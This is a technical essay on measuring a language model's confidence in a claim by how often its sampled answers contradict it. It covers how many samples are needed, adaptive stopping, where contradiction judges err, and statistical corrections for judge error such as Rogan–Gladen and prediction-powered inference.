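*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025), which trains models to state their confidence, used 1,000 samples per question for its smaller models. AUROC levelled off as the number of samples increased, and the researchers chose 1,000 because they expected little improvement beyond that.

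Very small samples produce many ties. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compared each answer with three others, which allows only four possible scores. The AUROC was 0.765 for a DeepSeek model and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers, and two of Claude's eight, matched all three others. The paper attributes these matches to misconceptions that the model repeats in every sample. Three samples can't establish that, because an answer the model gives only 70 per cent of the time will match all three with probability 0.34.

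Whether 10 or 20 samples are enough depends on the goal, which may be to rank claims by contradiction rate, estimate the average rate over a dataset, or estimate the rate for a single claim. The table below covers all three goals for an invented dataset of 1,000 questions with one claim each. The mean and standard deviation of the true contradiction rates are both 0.3.

| N | Ranking: correlation between estimated and true rates | Dataset average: standard error | One claim with r = 0.3: standard error |
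|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.012 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

For ranking claims in a dataset with a wide spread of rates, 10 samples per claim are usually enough and 20 are better, which fits the levelling-off in the published results. Claims with similar rates are harder to rank. With 20 samples each, a claim with r = 0.1 ranks above one with r = 0.3 in 93 per cent of cases. If the second claim has r = 0.2, the order is right in 75 per cent of cases, the claims tie in 12 per cent, and the order is reversed in 13 per cent.

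For a dataset average, even two samples per question are nearly as good as 100. If σ² is the variance of the true rates across questions and M is the number of questions, the standard error of the average is

√([σ² + average of r(1 − r)/N] / M)

More samples per question reduce only the second term in the square brackets, while more questions reduce both. Sampling ten answers to each of 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 0.010, while sampling two answers to each of 5,000 questions gives 0.005 with the same total of 10,000 answers. Spreading the answers over more questions works only for plain averages, because a share above a threshold or an average entropy still has a bias that more questions do not remove.

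Ten or twenty samples are too few to estimate the model's confidence in a single claim precisely. With 20 samples, an estimated confidence of 0.7 has a Wilson interval from 0.48 to 0.85. That precision is enough to distinguish a claim the model usually repeats from one it usually contradicts, but not to choose between similar phrases such as "likely" and "quite likely".

### Spending samples where they matter

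With a fixed N, a claim that every answer repeats gets as many samples as one that half of them contradict. Adaptive methods decide how many samples to draw as the answers come in. Ciosek and colleagues keep sampling until the variance of their entropy estimate falls below a chosen limit, so questions with varied answers get more samples. (The inequality in the paper's printed condition is reversed.) The method needed 59 per cent as many samples as ordinary semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC, though some of this reduction comes from its better entropy estimator.

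Other methods sample to find the model's most common answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) draws two answers to every question and uses the rest of a fixed budget on questions where the two disagree. In its example, four questions share a budget of 16 samples. Sampling stops for two questions after two matching answers, and the other two get six samples each in total. Earlier methods apply a stopping rule to each question separately, so the total number of samples is not known in advance. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) bases its stopping rule on a prior, which can come from the distribution of the model's answers to related questions.

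Finding the most common answer is easier than measuring a contradiction rate, and a stopping rule that works well for finding that answer can bias the estimated rate. Suppose a researcher draws two samples, stops if neither contradicts the claim, and otherwise draws eight more and averages all ten. If the true contradiction rate r is 0.3, sampling stops after two answers in 49 per cent of cases, with an estimated rate of 0. The estimate averages 0.18 over all cases, so a true confidence of 0.70 appears as 0.82 on average. Stopping at the first contradiction instead overestimates the rate on average. If r = 0.1, the estimate, which is one divided by the number of samples drawn, averages 0.26.

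One way to avoid this bias is to use the first few samples only to decide how many more to draw, then estimate the rate from the later samples alone. Another is to sample until the m-th contradiction, where m is at least 2. If this takes T samples, (m − 1)/(T − 1) is an unbiased estimate of r. Stopping early is also harmless when the result is a yes-or-no decision that further samples could not change. For example, if a claim gets a label only when at most two of 20 answers contradict it, sampling can stop at the third contradiction.

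*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a general tool for adaptive testing from the UK AI Security Institute. The tool estimates benchmark scores and stops sampling when a Bayesian interval for the score is narrow enough. By default, it stops when a 97 per cent interval is narrower than a limit the user sets. In nine test settings, each with about 200 questions and ten planned attempts per question, it skipped between 57 and 97 per cent of the attempts. Stopping early changed the overall score by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

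Those tests limited the interval's width to 0.05, which is feasible for a score averaged over many questions but can take too many samples for one claim. With a uniform prior, reaching that width takes about 80 samples for a claim that no answer contradicts and about 1,900 for a claim with a contradiction rate near 0.5. Pilditch also adds a precaution for scores below 1 per cent, where stopping early could miss a rare success: the tool treats the interval as five times its actual width, so it keeps sampling for longer. The same precaution would suit claims with no contradictions so far, because a few more samples might reveal the first one.

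## How contradiction judges work and where they err

The judge is also a language model and makes mistakes, although most of the calculations so far have assumed that its verdicts are right. A false contradiction lowers the estimated confidence in a claim, and a missed contradiction raises it.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A trained classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers usually take a general text model such as Microsoft's DeBERTa and fine-tune it on MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 sentence pairs collected by Williams and colleagues. Crowd workers read a sentence from a source such as a government report, a travel guide or a telephone transcript, and wrote one sentence for each of the three relations. Ilia and Aziz used one of these classifiers,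 which Eikema and colleagues had already used for their training data.

The pairs in MultiNLI are very different from sampled answers. The average premise has 22 words, and an automatic parser classed 98 per cent of the hypotheses as complete sentences. Sampled answers are often fragments such as "1932" or "Charles Darwin".

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that reads an instruction, a question and two answers, and writes a verdict. The prompt can include solved examples, which show how to treat cases that the word "contradiction" leaves unclear. Yona and colleagues give seven such examples. They label "professional basketball player" and "basketball player" as compatible descriptions of LeBron James's profession, but "right winger" and "striker" as contradictory answers about the position David Beckham typically plays. They also label "becomes enlarged" and "becomes irritated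 by something" as contradictory answers about what happens to veins under the skin when varicose veins occur, although a vein could be both.

These examples make the judge more likely to treat rival answers as contradictions even when both could be true, so changing them would change what the contradiction rate measures. This definition of contradiction is broader than the usual one in natural language inference, but it suits questions with a single correct answer.

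### Why the judge needs the question

"1961" and "1962" contradict each other only as answers to the same question. A prompted judge can read the question along with the answers, but most classifiers are trained on pairs of sentences with no question attached.

Adding the question to a classifier's input can make its judgments worse. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that putting each answer into a template with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" lowered the classifier's entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers, apparently because the format was unlike its training data. It is safer to have a language model turn the question and answer into one sentence, such as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", though this takes an extra model call for each answer.

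Another option is to train the judge with questions from the start. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, trained a model that turns a question and an answer into a list of numbers. Training moved correct answers to the same question closer together and pushed incorrect ones away from them. Leaving the question out of both training and testing lowered the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.759 to 0.742, a small drop that appeared in almost all of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Their model scores how similar two answers are, so it doesn't directly distinguish a contradiction from a neutral pair.

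When the question is missing, classifiers partly compensate by assuming that the two texts are about the same thing. Annotators usually make this assumption when they label NLI datasets, and models learn it from the labels. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, tested what happens when the assumption is false. They paired claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages that were mostly about something else, then hand-labelled 1,143 pairs that an existing classifier had classified as entailments or contradictions.

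Only 66 of those pairs were real contradictions. A classifier trained on five NLI datasets flagged 387 pairs, 61 of them correctly. Gemini Ultra, the model Yona and colleagues used as their judge, flagged 106 pairs after reading eight solved examples, 39 of them correctly. It raised far fewer false alarms but missed 27 of the 66 real contradictions. A classifier had already predicted a relation for each of these pairs, usually wrongly, so they were unusually difficult, and error rates on ordinary pairs should be lower.

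It is usually right to assume that sampled answers are about the same subject. One claim in the test was that Sabbir Khan made his debut as a director in 2001, while in the Wikipedia sentence "he" made his debut in 2009. Chen and colleagues labelled the pair ambiguous because "he" could be someone else. If both were answers to a question about Khan's debut, they would contradict each other. The assumption causes more errors when long answers mention several people and events.

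### Turning probabilities into verdicts

A classifier's three probabilities can be turned into a verdict in different ways. Suppose it assigns a pair of answers 0.25 for entailment, 0.30 for neutral and 0.45 for contradiction. The last column of the table shows the confidence in a claim if all ten sampled answers received these probabilities.

| Rule | Verdict | Amount added to the contradiction count | Confidence |
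|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the class with the highest probability | Contradiction | 1 | 0.00 |
| Require contradiction to exceed the other two combined | No contradiction | 0 | 1.00 |
| Average the raw probabilities | None | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Chen and colleagues used the first rule in their tests, and Ilia and Aziz use the second for their confidence scores. The second rule is the same as requiring a contradiction probability above 0.5. The first rule also flags every pair that the second flags, so the second never gives a lower confidence than the first.

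Averaging the raw probabilities, as Chauhan and colleagues do, avoids these jumps. If the probabilities are calibrated, so that 45 per cent of pairs with a score of 0.45 are contradictions, the average matches the true contradiction rate in the long run. Otherwise, small errors add up. If 20 sampled answers all agree with the claim but each gets a contradiction probability of 0.05, the confidence is 0.95, while either verdict rule would give 1.0.

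Studies that use the same classifier can report different confidence values for the same answers if they use its scores differently. A prompted judge that returns only a verdict avoids this problem, but its output doesn't show which verdicts were close.

### Common errors and their effects

The table lists the main causes of error. Some of the example pairs are invented.

| Cause | Example pair | Possible error | Effect on confidence |
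|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | "Charles Darwin" and "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" | False contradiction | Lowers it |
| Ranges of dates or numbers | "1932" and "the early 1930s" | False contradiction | Lowers it |
| Exact dates or numbers | "over 80 films" and "75" | Missed contradiction | Raises it |
| Aliases and spellings | "Poland" and "the early Polish state" | False contradiction | Lowers it |
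| Hedges | "Roger Michell" and "It is almost impossible that it was Roger Michell" | False contradiction | Lowers it |
| Negation | "It no longer makes cars" and "It does not make cars" | False contradiction | Lowers it |
| Several right answers | Two radio stations that carry the same programme | False contradiction | Lowers it |
| Missing knowledge that two answers agree | "Telavi" and "Kakheti", the region of Georgia that contains Telavi | False contradiction | Lowers it |
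| Missing knowledge that two answers conflict | "Lyon" and "Brittany" | Missed contradiction | Raises it |
| Order of the texts | Any pair whose verdict changes when the texts are swapped | Either | Either |

Differences in detail between answers are a serious problem for measures that require entailment. Hoche and colleagues took 20 sampled answers to each question, kept the correct ones and paired the shortest with the longest. A DeBERTa classifier gave 1,000 such pairs an average entailment probability of only 0.29. The average was 0.27 for another 1,000 pairs that matched a full sentence with a bare name, such as "The capital of France is Paris" with "Paris". These tests do not show how the remaining probability was split between neutral and contradiction. If most of it went to neutral, as one would expect, differences in detail would barely affect confidence estimates based on contradiction.

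Extra details can also be false. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, several answers correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added made-up history and statistics. The classifier failed to group these answers, and semantic entropy came close to its maximum even though they agreed on the capital. The project now extracts a short answer from each response and compares only the short answers. This also helps with contradiction rates, because two invented histories can conflict even when both answers name the same city.

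A judge that is too strict about wording can mistake aliases for contradictions. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to match answers against reference answers, and compared it with a 235-billion-parameter version. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4 per cent on average, but the smaller model more often rejected rewordings that were not obvious. If a contradiction judge does the same, it will make a model look less sure when the model has only varied its wording.

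Small classifiers can also rely on individual words. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025) tested ELECTRA, a small classifier, on sentence pairs altered with negations, synonyms and other changes, and its accuracy fell by 14.9 percentage points to 74.9 per cent. Words such as "no" and "not" could bias the classifier towards contradiction even when the two sentences agreed, and heavy word overlap could bias it towards entailment. Overlap is a risk with sampled answers, because "The book was written by Charles Darwin" and "The book was written by Alfred Wallace" share every word except the name. If the classifier missed that contradiction, the confidence estimate would rise.

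Sentence structure can mislead a classifier too. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that a clause beginning with "Even though" could produce a high contradiction score without any contradiction. Classifiers also treated accusations and expected events as facts. A classifier could therefore judge that an answer such as "Many guidebooks say 1930, but the bridge opened in 1932" contradicts the claim that the bridge opened in 1932.

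A classifier may misjudge hedges and refusals even when they contain no rival claim. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) checked how a DeBERTa classifier grouped ten answers to each of 100 questions and found errors in 6 per cent of cases. In most of these, the classifier separated long refusals, or answers beginning "I am not sure, but...", that expressed the same lack of knowledge. Such errors raise semantic entropy, but they affect the contradiction rate only if the classifier also labels the answers contradictory.

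Questions with several right answers can produce false contradictions. Yona and colleagues give two responses to a question about which station carries Rush Limbaugh in Alabama. The first names one station in Birmingham and one in Huntsville, and the second names a different Birmingham station. All three could have carried the programme, but a judge that treats the question as having only one right answer will flag a contradiction.

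A judge may also lack a fact that connects two answers. A classifier labeled one of Chen and colleagues' pairs a contradiction when the premise was that "Same Old Love" was performed on several television shows and the claim was that it is a work of music. Large prompted models probably make fewer such mistakes because they have learned more facts, but they are still likely to have trouble with obscure people and places, such as those in PopQA.

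### Swapping the two texts

A judge's verdict on a contradiction can depend on which text comes first, though it should not. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) swapped the sentences in pairs about mathematics and found 49 contradictions that did not hold in both directions. That is about a tenth of the total, which the paper gives both as 495 and as five times 93, or 465. Human annotators were even less consistent in an earlier study of another dataset. The rate may differ for short answers, which are usually simpler than mathematical statements.

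Running the judge on each pair of texts in both orders reveals when the verdict depends on the order, but it doubles the number of verdicts. Averaging the two verdicts counts a disagreement as half a contradiction. Requiring both verdicts to be "contradiction" gives a higher confidence, and requiring only one gives a lower confidence. A study that uses only one order should use the same one throughout, because otherwise two claims could get different scores just from how the texts were arranged.

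### Disagreement between people

Measuring a judge's errors requires a set of correct verdicts, but people do not always agree on them. In MultiNLI, an individual label matched the majority 88.7 per cent of the time, and 1.8 per cent of pairs had no majority. The labels that Bowman and colleagues collected were about as consistent. For the MultiNLI pair "Met my first girlfriend that way" and "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", three of the four people who checked it chose contradiction and the fourth chose neutral.

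Chen and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to uncertainty about whether two sentences describe the same situation. They found that people disagree more when they can't safely assume that the situation is shared. People should therefore agree more often about sampled answers, which respond to the same question, than about MultiNLI pairs. Deciding only between "contradiction" and "no contradiction" should also be easier than choosing among three labels. Some disagreement will remain, for instance over whether "about 80" contradicts "75". Validating a judge against one person's labels treats that person's choice as correct in such cases.

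### How well the judges perform

Yona and colleagues checked their judge on 100 randomly chosen examples. They calculated confidence scores from the judge's verdicts and from their own labels, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97. This is strong evidence that the judge ranks claims in nearly the right order, but weaker evidence that the scores themselves are right, since correlation is unaffected by errors that shift or stretch all the scores in the same way. For example, a judge that missed one in five contradictions on every question would give scores that were too high but still almost perfectly correlated with the true ones.

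Eikema and colleagues tested individual verdicts instead. They labelled 100 pairs, each with one greedy answer and one sampled answer, and GPT-5 agreed with their labels on 92. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from about 85 to 96 per cent. The answers came from a model trained to add hedges, so the test was fairly demanding. The result does not apply to the DeBERTa classifier they used for their training data.

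Neither figure separates false contradictions from missed ones. If 30 of the 100 pairs were real contradictions, GPT-5's eight errors could be eight missed contradictions out of 30 or eight false ones out of 70. Missed contradictions would make the estimated confidence too high, and false ones would make it too low.

Other recent tests of judges on short answers check whether they can group answers by meaning:

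- Xia and colleagues had GPT-4o group answers to questions from four datasets, then asked two people and GPT-5.5 to review 200 of its decisions. The people approved 97.5 and 96.5 per cent of the groupings, and GPT-5.5 approved 90.5 per cent. Reviewers who see a proposed grouping may accept it more readily than they would have produced it themselves, so these rates are probably somewhat generous.
- *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) used Qwen2.5 models to score how well five answers about an image agreed with each other. On 100 such lists, the judge's score matched the one agreed by two experts 66 per cent of the time, and was within one point 91 per cent of the time.
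- Eikema and colleagues compared a prompted judge's groups with hand-made ones for ten questions. The two agreed on whether a pair of answers belonged together 96 per cent of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was only 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A judge that groups equivalent answers well may still be poor at detecting contradictions, because two answers can differ in meaning without contradicting each other. Eikema and colleagues use "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as an example in both of their prompts, where the correct verdicts are "not equivalent" and "no contradiction". A test of a judge used to measure contradiction rates therefore needs pairs like these, and enough real contradictions to show how many the judge misses.

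## How judge errors distort the estimate and how to correct it

A judge can flag a sampled answer because the answer really contradicts the claim, or because the judge has misread a compatible one. Real contradictions make up a share r of the answers, and the judge flags a fraction Se of them. Of the remaining 1 − r, it wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp. Adding the two gives the judged rate:

q = Se · r + (1 − Sp)(1 − r)

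With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, this becomes q = 0.05 + 0.85r. The estimated confidence then averages 1 − q = 0.95 − 0.85r.

| True contradiction rate r | True confidence | Average estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.865 | −0.035 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.525 | +0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.185 | +0.085 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

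The judge's errors compress the scale, so true confidences from 0 to 1 produce estimates from 0.10 to 0.95. Every difference in confidence between two claims shrinks by 15 per cent, because it is multiplied by Se + Sp − 1 = 0.85, known as Youden's J. A judge with J = 0 flags contradictory and compatible answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information.

False alarms and missed contradictions cancel out when r = (1 − Sp)/[(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)], which is 0.05/0.15 = 1/3 here. The estimated confidence is too low when r is below this value and too high when r is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect. If such a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the model's measured accuracy is too high when its true accuracy is below 0.75 and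 too low when it is above.

Drawing more answers does not remove the bias, because the average of the verdicts converges to q rather than r. The size of the bias depends on whether the judge misses contradictions or raises false alarms. GPT-5 made eight errors on the 100 pairs on which Eikema and colleagues tested it. If 30 of those pairs were real contradictions and GPT-5 missed eight of them, a claim that every answer contradicts would score 0.27 on average instead of 0. If 30 were real contradictions but all eight errors were false alarms, a claim that no answer contradicts would score 0.89 on average instead of 1.

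### More samples or a better judge

The error of an estimate combines this bias with the binomial sampling error. If the judge's mistakes are independent from one answer to the next, the mean squared error is

(q − r)² + q(1 − q)/N

At r = 0.9, the judge above has q = 0.815. The squared bias is 0.085² = 0.0072 and the sampling term is 0.151/N, so the two are equal at about N = 21. The next table gives the typical error (the square root of their sum) at r = 0.9 for three judges.

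| Sampled answers | Perfect judge | Se 0.95, Sp 0.975 | Se 0.90, Sp 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.118 | 0.149 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.093 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.043 | 0.085 |

With 20 answers and the weakest judge, halving the judge's error rates improves the estimate slightly more than drawing 80 more answers. A perfect judge with 10 answers does about as well as the weakest judge with 100.

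The bias matches the sampling error at 19 answers when r = 0, at 95 when r = 0.1, and at about 400 when r = 0.5. More samples are therefore more worthwhile than a better judge for claims that the model contradicts about half the time, but for claims near either end of the scale, a better judge becomes more worthwhile after about 20 answers.

Averages over a dataset have little sampling error. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the standard error was 0.010. If the average contradiction rate were 0.1, this judge's bias would be 0.035, more than three times as large, and neither more answers nor more questions would reduce it. False alarms would add 0.045 to the judged rate, while missed contradictions would subtract only 0.01. On easy questions, it is therefore better to improve specificity first.

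False alarms also affect the wording in training data. On the scale that Eikema and colleagues used, "certain" requires a confidence above 0.90. With nine comparisons per answer, one false alarm lowers a perfect score to 0.89 and changes "certain" to "very likely". If the judge has a specificity of 0.95 and its errors are independent, 37 per cent of the claims that the model never contradicts would lose the word "certain".

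### Repeated answers repeat the judge's mistake

The formula for q describes an average over many claims and can be far off for any one of them, because sampled answers often repeat and a judge that misreads an answer once will usually misread it every time.

Suppose the claim is that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and 12 of 20 sampled answers are "Honolulu" while the other eight are "Hawaii". None of them contradicts the claim, so the confidence should be 1.0. If the judge wrongly treats "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as contradictory, it flags all 12 and the confidence falls to 0.4. The result is always one of these two values, never the 0.95 that the average formula predicts. With 2,000 samples in the same proportions, the same error would still give 0.4.

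The opposite mistake, missing a real contradiction, causes an error just as large. If 12 of 20 sampled answers contradict the claim and the judge misses all 12, the estimated confidence is 1.0 instead of 0.4.

Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of the distinct answers. If the judge always gives identical answers the same verdict, and its errors on different answers are independent, the verdicts are equivalent to only 1/(w₁² + w₂² + …) independent ones. Here that is 1/(0.6² + 0.4²) = 1.9. The sampling term in the error formula treats all 20 verdicts as independent, so it understates the error whenever answers repeat.

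Judging each distinct answer once, but more carefully, and weighting the verdict by how often the answer occurred reduces these errors. The Hawaii claim then needs two verdicts instead of 20, and even five verdicts per distinct answer would take only ten calls. Asking the same judge five times helps little if it lacks the relevant fact, so it is better to use a stronger model or several different ones. If three judges each misread 5 per cent of pairs independently, their majority would be wrong on 0.7 per cent. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

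If the judge errs on an answer that makes up a share w of the samples, the estimated confidence changes by w, so the most frequent answers are the most important to check. An evaluator who can check only one pair by hand should check the most common answer that the judge flagged, or the most common one that differs from the claim.

This approach takes little extra work when answers are single words or names. Full sentences rarely repeat exactly, so one must first either extract the short answer from each, which takes another 20 model calls, or group the answers by meaning. Grouping introduces its own errors, which can affect the same pairs. For example, a judge that wrongly labels "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as contradictory may also group them incorrectly.

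### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If Se and Sp are known, one can solve the equation for q to recover r. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

r̂ = (q̂ + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here q̂ is the observed share of flagged answers. If a judge with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95 flags 22 per cent of the answers in a dataset, then r̂ = (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.20, and the correction raises the average confidence from 0.78 to 0.80.

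The correction removes the bias but also divides the sampling error by J. This increases the error by 18 per cent when J = 0.85 and fivefold when J = 0.2. The table shows typical errors for one claim with 20 sampled answers, again assuming independent mistakes, and also that we know Se and Sp exactly.

| True contradiction rate | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.090 |
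| 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.131 |
| 0.9 | 0.122 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.079 |

The correction improves the estimate near the ends of the scale, where the bias is large, and makes it worse in between. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis from veterinary epidemiology that similarly found that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

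Corrected values can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the judge flags none of 20 answers, r̂ = −0.05/0.85 = −0.06, which gives a confidence of 1.06. If it flags all 20, the confidence is −0.12. Clipping such values to the range brings back part of the bias. For a claim that the model never contradicts, the judge flags nothing in 36 per cent of runs, and the negative values from those runs balance the positive values from the others. After clipping, the average estimated rate is 0.021 instead of 0. For a dataset average, one should therefore average the raw estimates, correct that average, and clip only the final number.

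In practice Se and Sp are estimates too, from pairs that people have labelled by hand, and their uncertainty belongs in the interval. Write m₁ for the number of labelled pairs that are real contradictions and m₀ for the number that are not. The approximate variance that Lee and colleagues give, with n for the number of pairs that only the judge has seen, is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

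Judging more pairs shrinks only the first term. In their simulation, with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, the 95 per cent interval for the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except where the two errors cancelled. The interval for the corrected score contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average without estimating Se and Sp. People label a small random sample of the pairs, and one subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its result on the rest:

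r̂ = q̂ − (share the judge flags in the labelled sample − share people flag in it)

Suppose the judge flags 22 per cent of 20,000 pairs. In a random sample of 200, it flags 46 and people flag 42, so it overstates the rate in the sample by 2 percentage points. Subtracting this error gives a corrected rate of 20 per cent. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get. If the judge is poor, the weight approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the hand labels.

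Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and that a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any method can be when the verdicts are yes or no. Applying their formulas to a judge with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95, a true rate of 0.2 and a very large number of unlabelled pairs gives these figures:

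| Method | Standard error with 100 labelled pairs | Labelled pairs needed for a 95% interval of ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 0.040 | 246 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.028 | 119 |
| PPI | 0.024 | 92 |
| PPI++ | 0.023 | 80 |

With a judge this good, the choice of correction matters less than using one, but the choice matters much more when the judge is weak. Chen, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and J was only 0.14 to 0.46. They treated a tenth of the data, 41 to 49 comparisons, as labelled. The 90 per cent intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.35 to 0.44 wide with PPI. With Rogan–Gladen they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so the widest covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

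The benefit of the judge depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's. If people label m of M pairs, PPI++ is about as precise as this many hand labels on their own:

m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/M)]

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. The judge in the table has ρ² = 0.67 when a fifth of the pairs are contradictions, so 100 hand labels combined with its verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 300 hand labels alone. Its ρ² falls to 0.41 when 5 per cent of the pairs are contradictions and to 0.23 when 2 per cent are, because false alarms make up more of what it flags. On a set of easy questions, where the model almost always repeats itself, hand labels alone may therefore be nearly as precise as hand labels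 combined with the judge.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of hand labels by more than half. This result applies to grading answers for correctness. Detecting contradictions is easier, since a judge can compare two answers without knowing which is right, so the reduction can be larger, as in the table.

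The labelled pairs must be a random sample of the pairs under study. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the pairs later used for the correction, because the judge then makes fewer mistakes on those pairs than on the rest. The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one simulation, a judge's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.81, yet tests on its raw scores found a nonexistent difference about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a sound test.

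### Error rates borrowed from other answers

Measuring the judge's errors once and reusing the result saves the expense of labelling more data. Lee and colleagues show that this works with Rogan–Gladen when only the contradiction rate changes and the judge's error rates stay the same. It doesn't work with PPI, which corrects for the judge's average error, because that average changes with the contradiction rate.

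For example, suppose the labelled pairs for the same judge come from hard questions with a contradiction rate of 0.5, where the judge understates the rate by 0.025. On easier questions with a true rate of 0.10, the judge's raw estimate is 0.135. PPI adds 0.025 to this, giving 0.16, which is further from the true rate than the raw estimate. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate of 0.10.

Rogan–Gladen's advantage disappears if Se and Sp change too. Fiedler derives the bias from applying model B's error rates to model A's answers. In the notation used here, it is

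[r · (Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − r) · (Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B

Suppose the judge has Se = 0.90 on both models' answers, but Sp = 0.95 on model B's and 0.90 on model A's, perhaps because model A writes longer sentences. If both models have a true contradiction rate of 0.10, a correction that uses Sp = 0.95 for both gives 0.10 for B and 0.153 for A. Model A would look less confident only because the judge wrongly flags more of its answers as contradictions.

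Fiedler tested for the problem on real data, using judges that read a model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question and decided whether it led to the right answer. On biology questions, Mistral Large accepted 99 per cent of the correct reasoning by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75 per cent of that by Gemma 3 12B. It also accepted most of the incorrect reasoning by both models, so J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The estimates below are medians over resampled data, so the differences do not match exactly.

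| Estimate of accuracy | Gemma | Qwen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Raw judge | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | 0.807 | 0.658 | +0.149 |

Correcting with borrowed error rates made the comparison worse than the raw one and put the wrong model clearly ahead, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.49 to −0.19. With each model's own error rates, the interval for the difference was −0.64 to +0.53, and the interval for Gemma's accuracy covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Only PPI++ got the direction right, but the true difference was just below its interval, which started at 0.059.

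The judge was better on mathematics questions, and its J did not differ significantly between the models. The models' accuracies were almost equal, but the borrowed correction still gave a difference of −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. A non-significant difference in J is therefore weak evidence that error rates can be shared. Contradiction judges for short answers probably have a much higher J than these judges, so the same mismatch would cause less error, but comparisons between models with similar confidence could still be wrong.

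Error rates can also differ between prompts for the same models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer marked responses that made unsupported claims, and another language model provided the reference labels. The scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92 per cent of 288 responses. Its false alarm rate was 1 in 38 under one condition and 7 in 21 under another, though with so few cases a statistical test could not rule out equal rates. But on 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer and by 2.3 according to the reference labels.

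Studies of hedging face the same risk when they compare a plain prompt with one that asks for hedges, because judges sometimes mistake a hedge for a denial. Eikema and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge only on answers from their hedging model, and GPT-5's error rates may well differ on the original models' plainer answers. Researchers could measure the difference with a separate labelled sample for each model.

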